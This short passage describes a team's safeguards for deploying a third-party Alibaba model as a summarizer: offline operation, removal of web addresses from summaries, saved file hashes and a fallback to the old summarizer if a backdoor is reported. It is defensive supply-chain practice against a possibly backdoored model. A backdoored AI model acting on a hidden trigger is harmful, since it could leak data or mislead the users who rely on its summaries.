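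If the results look normal, the team runs the model without internet access and removes any web addresses from its summaries. The team keeps its old summarizer ready and saves the hashes of both Alibaba's files and its own. If Alibaba withdraws the original or a credible report describes a backdoor in it, the team switches back to the old summarizer while it investigates.
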